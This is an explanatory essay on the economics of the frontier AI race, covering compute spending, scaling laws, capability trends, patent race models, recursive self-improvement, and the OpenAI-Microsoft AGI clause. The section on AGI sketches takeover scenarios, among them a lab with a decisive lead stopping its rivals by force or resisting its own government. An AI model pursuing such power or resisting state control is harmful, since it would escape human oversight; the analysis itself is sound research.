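As with Loury's result, the conclusion depends on how much customers gain, which is the difference between what the service is worth to them and what they pay. The table shows a simpler model than Rungcharoenkitkul's, with invented numbers. Four equal labs buy compute and divide the revenue in proportion to how much each buys, and doubling the total compute raises revenue by 41%.

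| Amounts in billions of dollars | Spending on compute | Revenue | Labs' profit | Customers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the labs together | 250 | 500 | 250 | 500 | 750 |
| Labs compete | 766 | 875 | 109 | 875 | 984 |
| Best for labs and customers together | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The competing labs spend about three times what would be best for them as a group, but only about three-quarters of what would be best when customers' gains are included. The BIS report measures the industry's surplus as revenue minus capital spending and debt payments, which excludes customers' gains. Rungcharoenkitkul's ratios compare spending with a social optimum, and they would fall if customers gain more from AI than the model assumes.

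This defence applies better to compute used for serving customers than to compute used for training. A data centre that lets a lab serve more users benefits those users. But if four labs each train a model of about the same quality, customers gain much less from the fourth model than it cost to train, and that spending mostly affects which lab wins. The size of the over-investment therefore depends partly on how labs divide compute between training and serving customers.

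If the four firms in the Tullock contest expect to recover half of what they spend on compute by reselling it, each spends $375 billion instead of $187.5 billion, because compute is effectively half price. Their expected net loss is unchanged. Their capital spending therefore overstates the waste, but it also exposes them to a fall in resale value. If they recover only a fifth, the four lose a total of $1.2 trillion competing for a $1 trillion prize.

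The hardware also loses value quickly. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, partly because of heat and electrical stress and partly because newer chips make them obsolete. Nvidia's GB200, for example, produces answers four to five times faster than the H100. Some older chips must still be worth running while compute is scarce, but a bust would end that scarcity.

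Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, calls the build-out a productive bubble and argues that investing ahead of revenue is neither unusual nor necessarily disastrous. The telecoms crash of 2001 is a precedent, since it left long-lived equipment that new companies bought cheaply. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, doubt that an AI crash would do the same, because the chips would wear out or become obsolete before new companies could benefit. Buildings and power connections last longer, but they are probably the less expensive part.

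VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that bubbles in new technology can bring real benefits when shareholders finance them, and that policymakers have little reason to worry even if those shareholders lose heavily, provided that AI investment doesn't rely on bank credit or encourage risk-taking elsewhere. According to LaC News24, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects borrowing to grow by another $400 billion in 2027. Bondholders, like banks, expect repayment whether or not the models succeed.

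## Is progress at the frontier predictable or a matter of chance?

In patent race models, money raises a firm's chance of making a discovery but never guarantees it. Labs commit billions of dollars to data centres years before they train the models that will run there, which would be reckless if progress were that random. Researchers can predict one measure of a model's quality quite well from the compute used to train it. They are much worse at predicting what the model will be able to do, or when a new method will change the rate of progress.

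### Scaling laws

The predictable measure is the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, its loss on that token is $-\log p$, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls smoothly as a power of the model's size, the amount of training data or the compute. Later researchers added a constant because it fitted the results better, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains. The law now usually reads

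$$L(C)=L_\infty+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is compute, $L_\infty$ is a floor that extra compute cannot lower, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers estimate by training a series of smaller models. The exponent $\alpha$ is small for language models. If it were 0.05, ten times as much compute would remove only 11% of the loss above the floor, and removing half of it would take about a million times as much. These returns are poor, but a lab can forecast them before it pays for a large training run.

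The forecast can still be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local description of the data, not a theorem, because its slope can differ between ranges of sizes.

The loss also depends on how a lab divides its compute between model size and training data. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes an approximation by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) that training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. Kaplan's group had recommended using extra compute mainly for larger models. Hoffmann's group, at DeepMind, found that size and data should grow at the same pace, so a lab with ten times the compute should make each about 3.2 times as large. By that standard, many large models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size. Labs could now reach a lower loss with the same compute, so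 the curve relating loss to compute shifted even though it had been smooth.

### What reasoning models changed

Both groups studied the first round of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since OpenAI's o1-preview appeared in 2024, labs have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which produces reasoning models through trial and error. According to *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), these models do better when they can reason for longer, so a lab can also improve performance by using more compute while a model answers.

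Researchers have begun to look for scaling laws in reinforcement learning too. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) studies 63 models that learned from over 50,000 mathematics problems. Curves fitted to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn, though each increase in size helped less than the one before. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute, but notes that few such studies exist.

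It is unclear whether to forecast a model's score by extending a straight line, on which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, or an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems, then 50% after its compute doubles and 60% after it doubles again. The straight line predicts 70% and 80% after two more doublings. An S-curve that levels off at 80% can fit the first three results exactly but predict 68% and 73%.

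*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two curves on real training runs, and both fitted almost perfectly. Their predictions in mathematics were reliable up to twice the compute, but coding and planning results varied more. Most researchers can't afford to train long enough to see the curve level off, so they have little chance of telling the two apart.

### Two steady trends

The best evidence that progress is predictable comes from tests of ability. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its *Epoch Capabilities Index* had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The trend changed little over those two years, even as new methods and new leaders appeared.

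The other trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of each system's chance of success against task length, and the length at which that chance is 50% is the system's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that an exponential fits the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A system's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

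*30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), from the business professor Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes the gains as "startlingly regular", with eight doublings taking AI from four-minute tasks to 17-hour tasks by April 2026. The last point is uncertain because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. METR (2026) had expanded its set of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but by February the best models had almost exhausted even the larger set, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

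In November METR published new results on much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

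The regularity may also depend on the units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart therefore does not mean that models gained the same amount of ability each year.

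Labs' own records also point to a shorter time horizon than METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, AI systems that work through a task by themselves, succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That puts the 50% horizon on OpenAI's everyday work at a few hours at most, far below Mollick's 17 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between real work and extrapolations of METR's chart is widening. He may be right that real-world performance is lower and improving more slowly than those extrapolations, but a success rate that doubles in seven months is hardly evidence that progress is random.

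### Breaks in the trends

In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models after the first round of training, measured on code from its own codebase that the models had not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the latest models. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to about 45% or more.

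Pretraining loss has not fallen steadily. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Even the slow period was uneven, because the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by more than three years at the average rate would have. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, not from better prediction of text.

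A sudden change of slope is hard to explain with compute alone. Under the scaling law, if compute doubled every year before the break, it would have to grow about 128-fold a year to make the loss fall seven times faster. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, which leaves open how much each contributed. A rival could match the result by buying more compute if the gain came mostly from compute, but would have to discover or copy the method if it came mostly from a new one.

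The break may also be partly a product of the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI concedes that its test data are limited, and others point out that it changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which affects the loss per token. Thezvi thinks the acceleration is real.

A lab also can't predict which abilities a lower loss will bring, according to Pachocki. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year before one with a loss of about 0.76 began solving them. Pachocki expects further surprises between 0.68 and 0.7. A lower loss doesn't always make a better product either. GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025, has about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. But smaller reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics, and OpenAI withdrew it from software developers within months.

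The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that the floor is also unknown. Forecasts depend heavily on its value. Suppose a lab wants to cut its loss from 0.8 to 0.7, with $\alpha$ at 0.05 and no new methods. This takes about 38 times as much compute if the floor is 0.2, and about a million times as much if the floor is 0.6.

Scores on ability tests have also begun to rise above their trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch index in November 2026. A rise of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would have reached only about 168. However, Epoch AI has changed the statistics behind the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so scores from different months may not be strictly comparable.

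METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, partly because AI now does some of the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. He adds that someone who saw only the publicly available models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. So even evaluators with access to a lab's unreleased models can estimate its rate of progress only roughly.

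### How chance can produce a smooth trend

Progress can follow a steady trend even if each discovery is random. Suppose a lab makes many small improvements, each at a random moment as in Loury's model, and averages $\lambda$ of them a year. The number in any one year typically varies by about $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With 100 improvements a year, that is 10% of the total, and the lab's progress looks nearly certain. With one a year, it is 100%, and progress looks as random as in a patent race.

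The table applies this to two equally good labs that start level and don't copy each other. The improvements in the table are all the same size, and nobody has counted them in a real lab.

| Improvements per lab per year | Typical variation in a year's progress | Typical gap between the labs after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 17 months |
| 10 | 32% | 5 months |
| 100 | 10% | 1.7 months |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.5 months |

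OpenAI and Google have overtaken each other by about a point on the Epoch index, which is less than a month of progress. Luck alone would produce a gap that small if each lab made a few hundred improvements a year. Copying also narrows gaps, and improvements differ greatly in size, so progress probably consists of many small advances and an occasional large one, such as reasoning. The industry's trend is even smoother than a single lab's, because it follows whichever lab is ahead, so one lab's bad year doesn't show.

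### When a small lead ends the race

If progress were certain and firms could see how far along their rivals were, theory would predict much less competition than there is in AI. In a patent race model without chance, which Fudenberg and colleagues attribute to Dasgupta and Stiglitz among others, a firm with even the smallest advantage can behave like a monopolist and still keep its rivals out.

Fudenberg and colleagues show why using a race with a known number of steps. Suppose two firms need four steps to win a prize of $20 billion. In each period a firm can stop, walk (one step for $1 billion) or sprint (two steps for $3 billion). Each knows its rival's position at the start of the period but not what the rival will do next. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and a coin toss decides a tie.

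A single firm would walk all the way and earn $16 billion. If two firms start level, both sprint. Each pays $6 billion for an even chance of the prize and expects a net gain of $4 billion, so together they expect $8 billion, half of what a single firm would earn.

Now suppose the leader has two steps left and the follower has four. Even if the follower sprints while the leader walks, the leader will then have one step left and the follower two. From there the leader can guarantee a win by sprinting, because it will finish one step ahead even if the follower sprints too. The leader sprints often enough that the chance that it walks instead is worth no more to the follower than the cost of another sprint. The follower would spend $3 billion to reach a position worth nothing, so it quits at once.

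| Steps left | What the leader does | What the follower does | Leader's expected profit | Follower's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 each | Sprints | Sprints | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Leader 3, follower 4 | Sprints 57% of the time, otherwise walks | Quits 89% of the time, otherwise sprints | $15.8 billion | 0 |
| Leader 2, follower 4 | Walks | Quits | $18 billion | 0 |

A bigger prize makes firms compete harder when they are level or one step apart, but it never brings a follower that is two steps behind back into the race. The large sums at stake in AI therefore can't by themselves explain why the laggards keep competing.

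### Why the laggards are still racing

The argument works backwards from the last step, and frontier AI has no agreed last step. Even if progress is measured only by loss, nobody knows how low loss can go. The loser also gets nothing in the patent race model, while a lab a few months behind can still sell its AI model, though at a lower price.

Labs can also hide their progress for much longer than one step. A lab may train and test a model for months before rivals learn how good it is. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its losses gives competitors a clearer view of its position. A follower that can't see how far behind it is may stay in a race it would otherwise leave, and it may catch up before the leader notices.

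In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the follower must spend as much on each step as the leader did. In AI the follower usually spends less, because it can distil the leader's model, read published research or simply know that a method works. New methods can also reduce a lead, as reasoning did when DeepSeek matched much of OpenAI's work within months.

A large company can fall behind and recover, as Google did. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the Epoch index in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call this Google's closest approach to the frontier since February. The theory is partly right, however. By Mollick's count, twenty models have held first place since GPT-4 lost its lead in 2024, and all of them came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Other labs have stayed in the market without ever reaching first place.

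### Safe and risky research

A laggard can also change the kind of research it does. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) studies an endless race in which firms choose between a steady technology and one with more variable results. Under certain conditions, the leader chooses the steady technology and the laggard chooses the variable one, because the laggard has little to lose. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson) finds the same for patient players who are far enough ahead or behind. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds that the follower in a two-stage patent race is more likely to take the riskier path.

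A laggard can have a better chance of overtaking the leader if it tries a different method, even a less promising one. Suppose a laggard is three months behind, and both labs can try a popular method that has a 60% chance of adding six months of progress. If both try it, they succeed or fail together, and the laggard stays three months behind. Another method has only a 40% chance of adding the same six months, but its success doesn't depend on whether the popular one works. If the leader tries the popular method and the laggard tries the other, the laggard has a 16% chance of overtaking the leader, because its own method must work and the leader's must fail.

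The drawback is slower progress on average. The laggard now expects to gain 2.4 months instead of 3.6, so the expected gap widens from 3 months to 4.2. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) shows that leaders can pull further ahead for this reason alone, even if they spend no more than their rivals.

The evidence from AI is thin, because labs rarely announce the research bets that failed. Many followers seem to do the opposite of what these models predict and quickly adopt methods that the leaders have already proved. DeepSeek's work on cheaper training is more original, but a shortage of chips would explain it as well as a willingness to take risks would. Copying makes sense if a lab can make money while a few months behind the leader, since it then has income to lose. A lab that believes only the leader will make money has much more reason to bet on a method that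 nobody else is trying.

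## Would AGI or a decisive lead end the race?

A patent race ends with the first discovery. The race in frontier AI might end if a lab built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. It might also end if a lab got so far ahead that no rival could catch up, whether or not anyone called its model AGI. If either event is coming, the backwards reasoning used in patent race models works again, and a small lead today could be worth an enormous amount.

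### The argument for a finish line

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the second possibility a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one if its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, starts from this definition. A lab with such a lead wouldn't need a patent because it could stop its rivals itself.

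The best argument that a lab could gain a decisive lead concerns automated AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. If a lab's model became good enough to do the lab's own research, the lab could run thousands of copies, and the improvements they found would make the next copies better researchers. A rival four months behind would have to compete using human researchers for those four months. If the leader went from human-level AI to something far beyond it in that time, it might be able to stop the rival from finishing its own human-level AI, by taking its customers, buying up the chips or using force.

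### When research speeds itself up

Better AI speeds up research, but discoveries also get harder to make, so Good's conclusion may not hold. Eth and Davidson (2025) summarize the balance between these two effects in a single number, $r$, which is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. Software has doubled when a lab needs half the compute for the same result. Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips do more of it, so each doubling of software also doubles research effort. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling leads to more than one further doubling and progress accelerates without extra chips, while if $r$ is below 1, progress slows down again.

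Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a more general condition. Let $A$ be the quality of the software, $\dot A$ the rate at which it improves, and $C$ the capabilities of the AI. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

where each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity rises when the second rises by 1%. The first term covers the effect of existing software on further discoveries. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The second term covers AI's help with the research. Better software makes the AI more capable, and more capable AI improves the software faster.

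We can connect the two versions by writing the rate of improvement as $\dot A=L^{a}A^{1-b}$, where $L$ is research effort, $a$ measures how much extra effort helps and $b$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the work, $L$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate of software, $\dot A/A$, is proportional to $A^{a-b}$. This growth rate rises over time only if $a>b$, or equivalently $r=a/b>1$.

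The table applies this to two labs, the second of which automates its research four months after the first and learns nothing from the first lab's work. Sytsma reports that Eth and Davidson estimate the current doubling time of software at about six months and think automation could cut it to one or two. The table assumes that the first doubling takes two months and that $a$ is 1.

| $r$ | Leader's software after 12 months | Rival's software at that point | Leader's advantage | Advantage after 24 months |
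|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 times as good as at the start | 7.6 times | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1.0 | 64 times | 16 times | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| 1.3 | About 13,000 times | 48 times | About 260-fold | The formula reaches infinity in month 14 |

The rival is four months behind in every row, and only the value of those four months changes. When $r$ is 0.7, the leader's advantage shrinks even if the rival copies nothing. When $r$ is 1.3, it becomes overwhelming within a year. The infinity means only that the formula no longer applies, since some resource would run short first.

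A lab can still gain a lot from automation if $r$ is below 1. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, an unsigned blog post, reports that full automation with $r$ at 0.7 would produce 3.5 years of progress in the first year. A leader would then be 2.5 years ahead of a rival that kept working at the old pace. But the rival could automate too, and the lead would end the race only if the leader used it to stop the others.

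### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made a first attempt to check the condition against data, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They find that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year, research would become 3.3 times as productive each year at 9% a point, and about seven times as productive at 15%.

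Engineers may overestimate how much their tools help, in which case the feedback is even weaker. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. In a note for METR (2026), two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

The labs' own measures show AI doing more of the research, but they don't directly measure how much this speeds up the next model. For example, OpenAI's agents have a rising success rate on research tasks of a few hours, which shows how much help the lab gets from its AI but little about the resulting speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its models. Anthropic uses the term recursive self-improvement for a system that could design and develop its own successor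 without help, and says that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is "not inevitable".

Other people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, however weak. It has already begun by that definition, but not by Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term for this reason. They also distinguish between whether AI could do the research as cheaply and as well as people and whether a lab uses it to do so, which regulation or habit might delay.

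To measure the feedback, outsiders would need to know how fast each lab's algorithms improve, how it divides its research budget between people, data and compute, and what share of its technical advances AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish all three.

Even if the condition held at first, it might not last. A lab could run short of data, or of chips to run experiments and AI researchers. It might also still need people to judge which ideas are worth trying. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could improve quickly at the narrow skill of making algorithms more efficient but slowly at the work customers pay for. The leader would then gain much more on its own measures than in the market.

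### Decisive economic advantage

Sytsma asks whether a temporary lead could become permanent through ordinary economic growth, without a military victory or a sudden leap in AI. He calls this a decisive economic advantage, which exists when the lead's own effects widen it and no policy available to the follower can restore the balance.

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and AI that can replace human workers completely. It tracks three gaps between them, in the quality of their technology ($\Delta x$), in how widely they deploy it ($\Delta z$) and in their hardware ($\Delta h$). The gaps are in logarithms, so zero means equality and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year by

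$$\dot{\Delta x}=\lambda_x\,\Delta x+\beta\min(\Delta z,\Delta h)$$

$$\dot{\Delta z}=\rho\,\Delta x+\lambda_z\,\Delta z-\tau\max(\Delta z-\Delta h,\,0)$$

$$\dot{\Delta h}=\mu\,\Delta y+\lambda_h\,\Delta h$$

where $\Delta y$ is the gap in income. The three $\lambda$ terms are what each gap does if left alone. At $-0.14$, for example, a gap halves in about five years as the follower imitates and catches up. If $\lambda_x$ is positive, better AI speeds up the improvement of AI, and the technology gap grows by itself.

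The other terms connect the gaps. Deployment improves the technology at rate $\beta$, because a country learns from using AI widely. Better technology increases deployment at rate $\rho$. Higher income pays for more hardware at rate $\mu$. If the leader tries to deploy more than its hardware allows, the shortage holds it back with strength $\tau$.

Income depends on both ordinary capital and AI. Investment can respond to higher productivity at once or gradually, and hardware can be plentiful or scarce, so there are four cases. The table lists the conditions under which the gaps close in each.

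| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | $\lambda_x+\lambda_z<0$ and $\lambda_x\lambda_z>\beta\rho$ | $\lambda_z<\tau$, $\lambda_x+\lambda_h+\mu<0$ and $\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)>\beta\mu$ |
| Slow investment | The same as with fast investment | $\lambda_z<\tau$, and the gaps in technology, hardware and capital must shrink together, which again requires $\lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)>\beta\mu$ |

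The products on the right of these conditions are feedback loops. With plentiful hardware, deployment improves technology and technology increases deployment. The lead grows if the strength of this loop, $\beta\rho$, exceeds $\lambda_x\lambda_z$, the product of the rates at which the two gaps would shrink on their own. Suppose both rates are about 20% a year, so that $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ is about 0.04. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, $\beta\rho$ is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, $\beta\rho$ is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, even though knowledge keeps leaking to the follower.

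When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, deploys more AI and learns from it. If $\lambda_x$ stays at $-0.2$, $\lambda_h$ is $-0.25$ and $\mu$ is 0.05, the lead now grows only if $\beta$ is above 0.8, so scarcity makes catching up easier here. Catching up still isn't guaranteed, because the poorer economy also faces the shortage. Slow investment delays the widening of the income gap but can't reverse it.

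### What the simulations show

Most of these values are unknown, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 20 years of competition 4,000 times. The leader's head start was 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The table shows how often the gap was the type that closes, and how often the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower.

| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
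|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A hundredfold gap after 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the remaining cases, the gap was widening but stayed below a hundredfold, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Longer head starts produced more extreme gaps but had little effect on whether the gap closed.

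Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive $\lambda_x$, which means AI progress was self-reinforcing. In 80 of the others, the gap came from the loop through hardware, and in two it came from the loop between deployment and technology.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma sampled and are not probabilities. He drew $\lambda_x$ evenly between $-0.30$ and 0.50, so about 62.5% of the simulations had self-reinforcing progress built in from the start. Within his ranges, a positive $\lambda_x$ breaks at least one condition in every cell of the table of conditions, so all of those cases had to diverge. The upper limit of 0.50 depends on the assumptions that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's gain in speed survives imitation.

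The results depend heavily on whether progress was self-reinforcing. Roughly 78% of the 2,500 or so simulations with self-reinforcing progress reached a hundredfold gap. Of the 1,500 or so without it, about 5% reached that gap and more than half converged. If only a tenth of the simulations had self-reinforcing progress and nothing else changed, the share with a hundredfold gap would fall from 51% to about 13%. The study is therefore much more informative about what a permanent lead would require than about how likely one is.

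Sytsma models whole economies, and AI labs may lose their leads much faster. The fastest imitation he samples would halve a technology gap in about 2.3 years, whereas open-weight models have matched older frontier models within months. Those lags don't directly measure how fast a lead decays, because the leader keeps advancing while the follower catches up. In his formulas, faster imitation raises the value of $\beta\rho$ needed for divergence. In the middle of his ranges, $\beta\rho$ is 0.25, far above the threshold of 0.034 when hardware is plentiful and $\lambda_x$ is $-0.15$. If imitation halved the technology gap every four months, the threshold would rise to about 0.47, and the same economies would converge.

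A decisive economic advantage would also be an unusual end to a race, because the leader must keep reinvesting to stay ahead, and the follower still has an income and a reason to buy AI.

### Why a lead might not last

The models of automated research leave out much of what slows a lab down. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but that friction will grow with each extra agent and chip, making progress closer to linear than explosive. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that labs need businesses to adopt their models and regulators to permit them, and that faster research speeds up neither. Neither essay measures the friction. The 9% estimate fits their view for now, but would stop fitting it if the gain per point kept rising.

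A lab with better software would also still depend on the same suppliers as its rivals, and those rivals may already have signed long contracts for the chips and electricity it needs. A chip maker would be unwise to help one lab eliminate the rest, because its only remaining customer could then dictate prices. Rivals would have less protection if better software let the leader pay far more for chips than they could.

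Rivals and governments would react too. Sytsma tests this by letting the follower act once the leader is five times richer. A strong attempt to restrict the leader's access to advanced compute and slow its growth in hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of those with it. Limiting the spread of the leader's AI to other countries prevented it in 19% and 1% of those cases, respectively. Acting earlier usually helped more. The 93% comes from only about 80 simulations, and the model leaves out how the weaker economy would impose such restrictions on the stronger one. So far the important chip controls have been imposed by the leader, with the United States restricting the Chinese labs that are trying to catch up.

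When the competing labs are in the same country, their government has more options. A lab with a decisive lead would still need electricity, land and courts to enforce its contracts, and a state that feared the lab could regulate it, break it up or take it over. The lab might be able to resist, but only if its AI had already given it the kind of power Bostrom describes.

### The AGI clause

A finish line is useful to a firm only if people can tell when someone has crossed it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The economists Korinek and Suh, whom Sytsma follows, require AI to perform all the tasks that humans can. A system that did most paid work better than people but failed at a few tasks would meet the first definition and not the second. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*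 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, so its definition assumes a finish line. If abilities keep rising along a steady trend, there may be no identifiable moment when that change happens.

OpenAI and Microsoft tried for almost seven years to write an AGI finish line into a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the wording from 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle whether that had happened, and OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI while Microsoft would gain from denying it.

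A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a weak indicator of what the technology can do. A lab could meet the definition by selling a very popular assistant, or fail to meet it with a brilliant system that competitors had copied.

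In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The new agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute limits, set well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

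The clause lasted six more months, until 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 but lost exclusivity, and OpenAI became free to sell through any cloud company. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* puts the share at 20% of revenue and the cap at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of sales. OpenAI gave no figure for the cap, and a source in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) thought it was probably annual.

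"We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, adding that Microsoft no longer had to fear the clause. Microsoft may have thought AGI was close, or it may equally have expected an expensive argument over what counts as AGI. The deal contained enough other concessions that it is impossible to work out what removing the clause was worth. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the expert panel is gone too, although OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention it.

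AGI would not have ended the race even under the old terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. The contract would have ended, but other labs could have kept training and selling their own models. Under the new terms, if OpenAI builds AGI before 2033, Microsoft will also have the right to sell it.

### Racing towards a line that may not exist

A lab decides how much to spend before it knows whether there is a finish line, so its decision depends on whether it believes there is one. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating, which reduces safety. Exactly one of them gets AGI first, and the second still earns something. Both accelerate if the perceived benefit of being first outweighs the perceived risk, even when both would be better off holding back.

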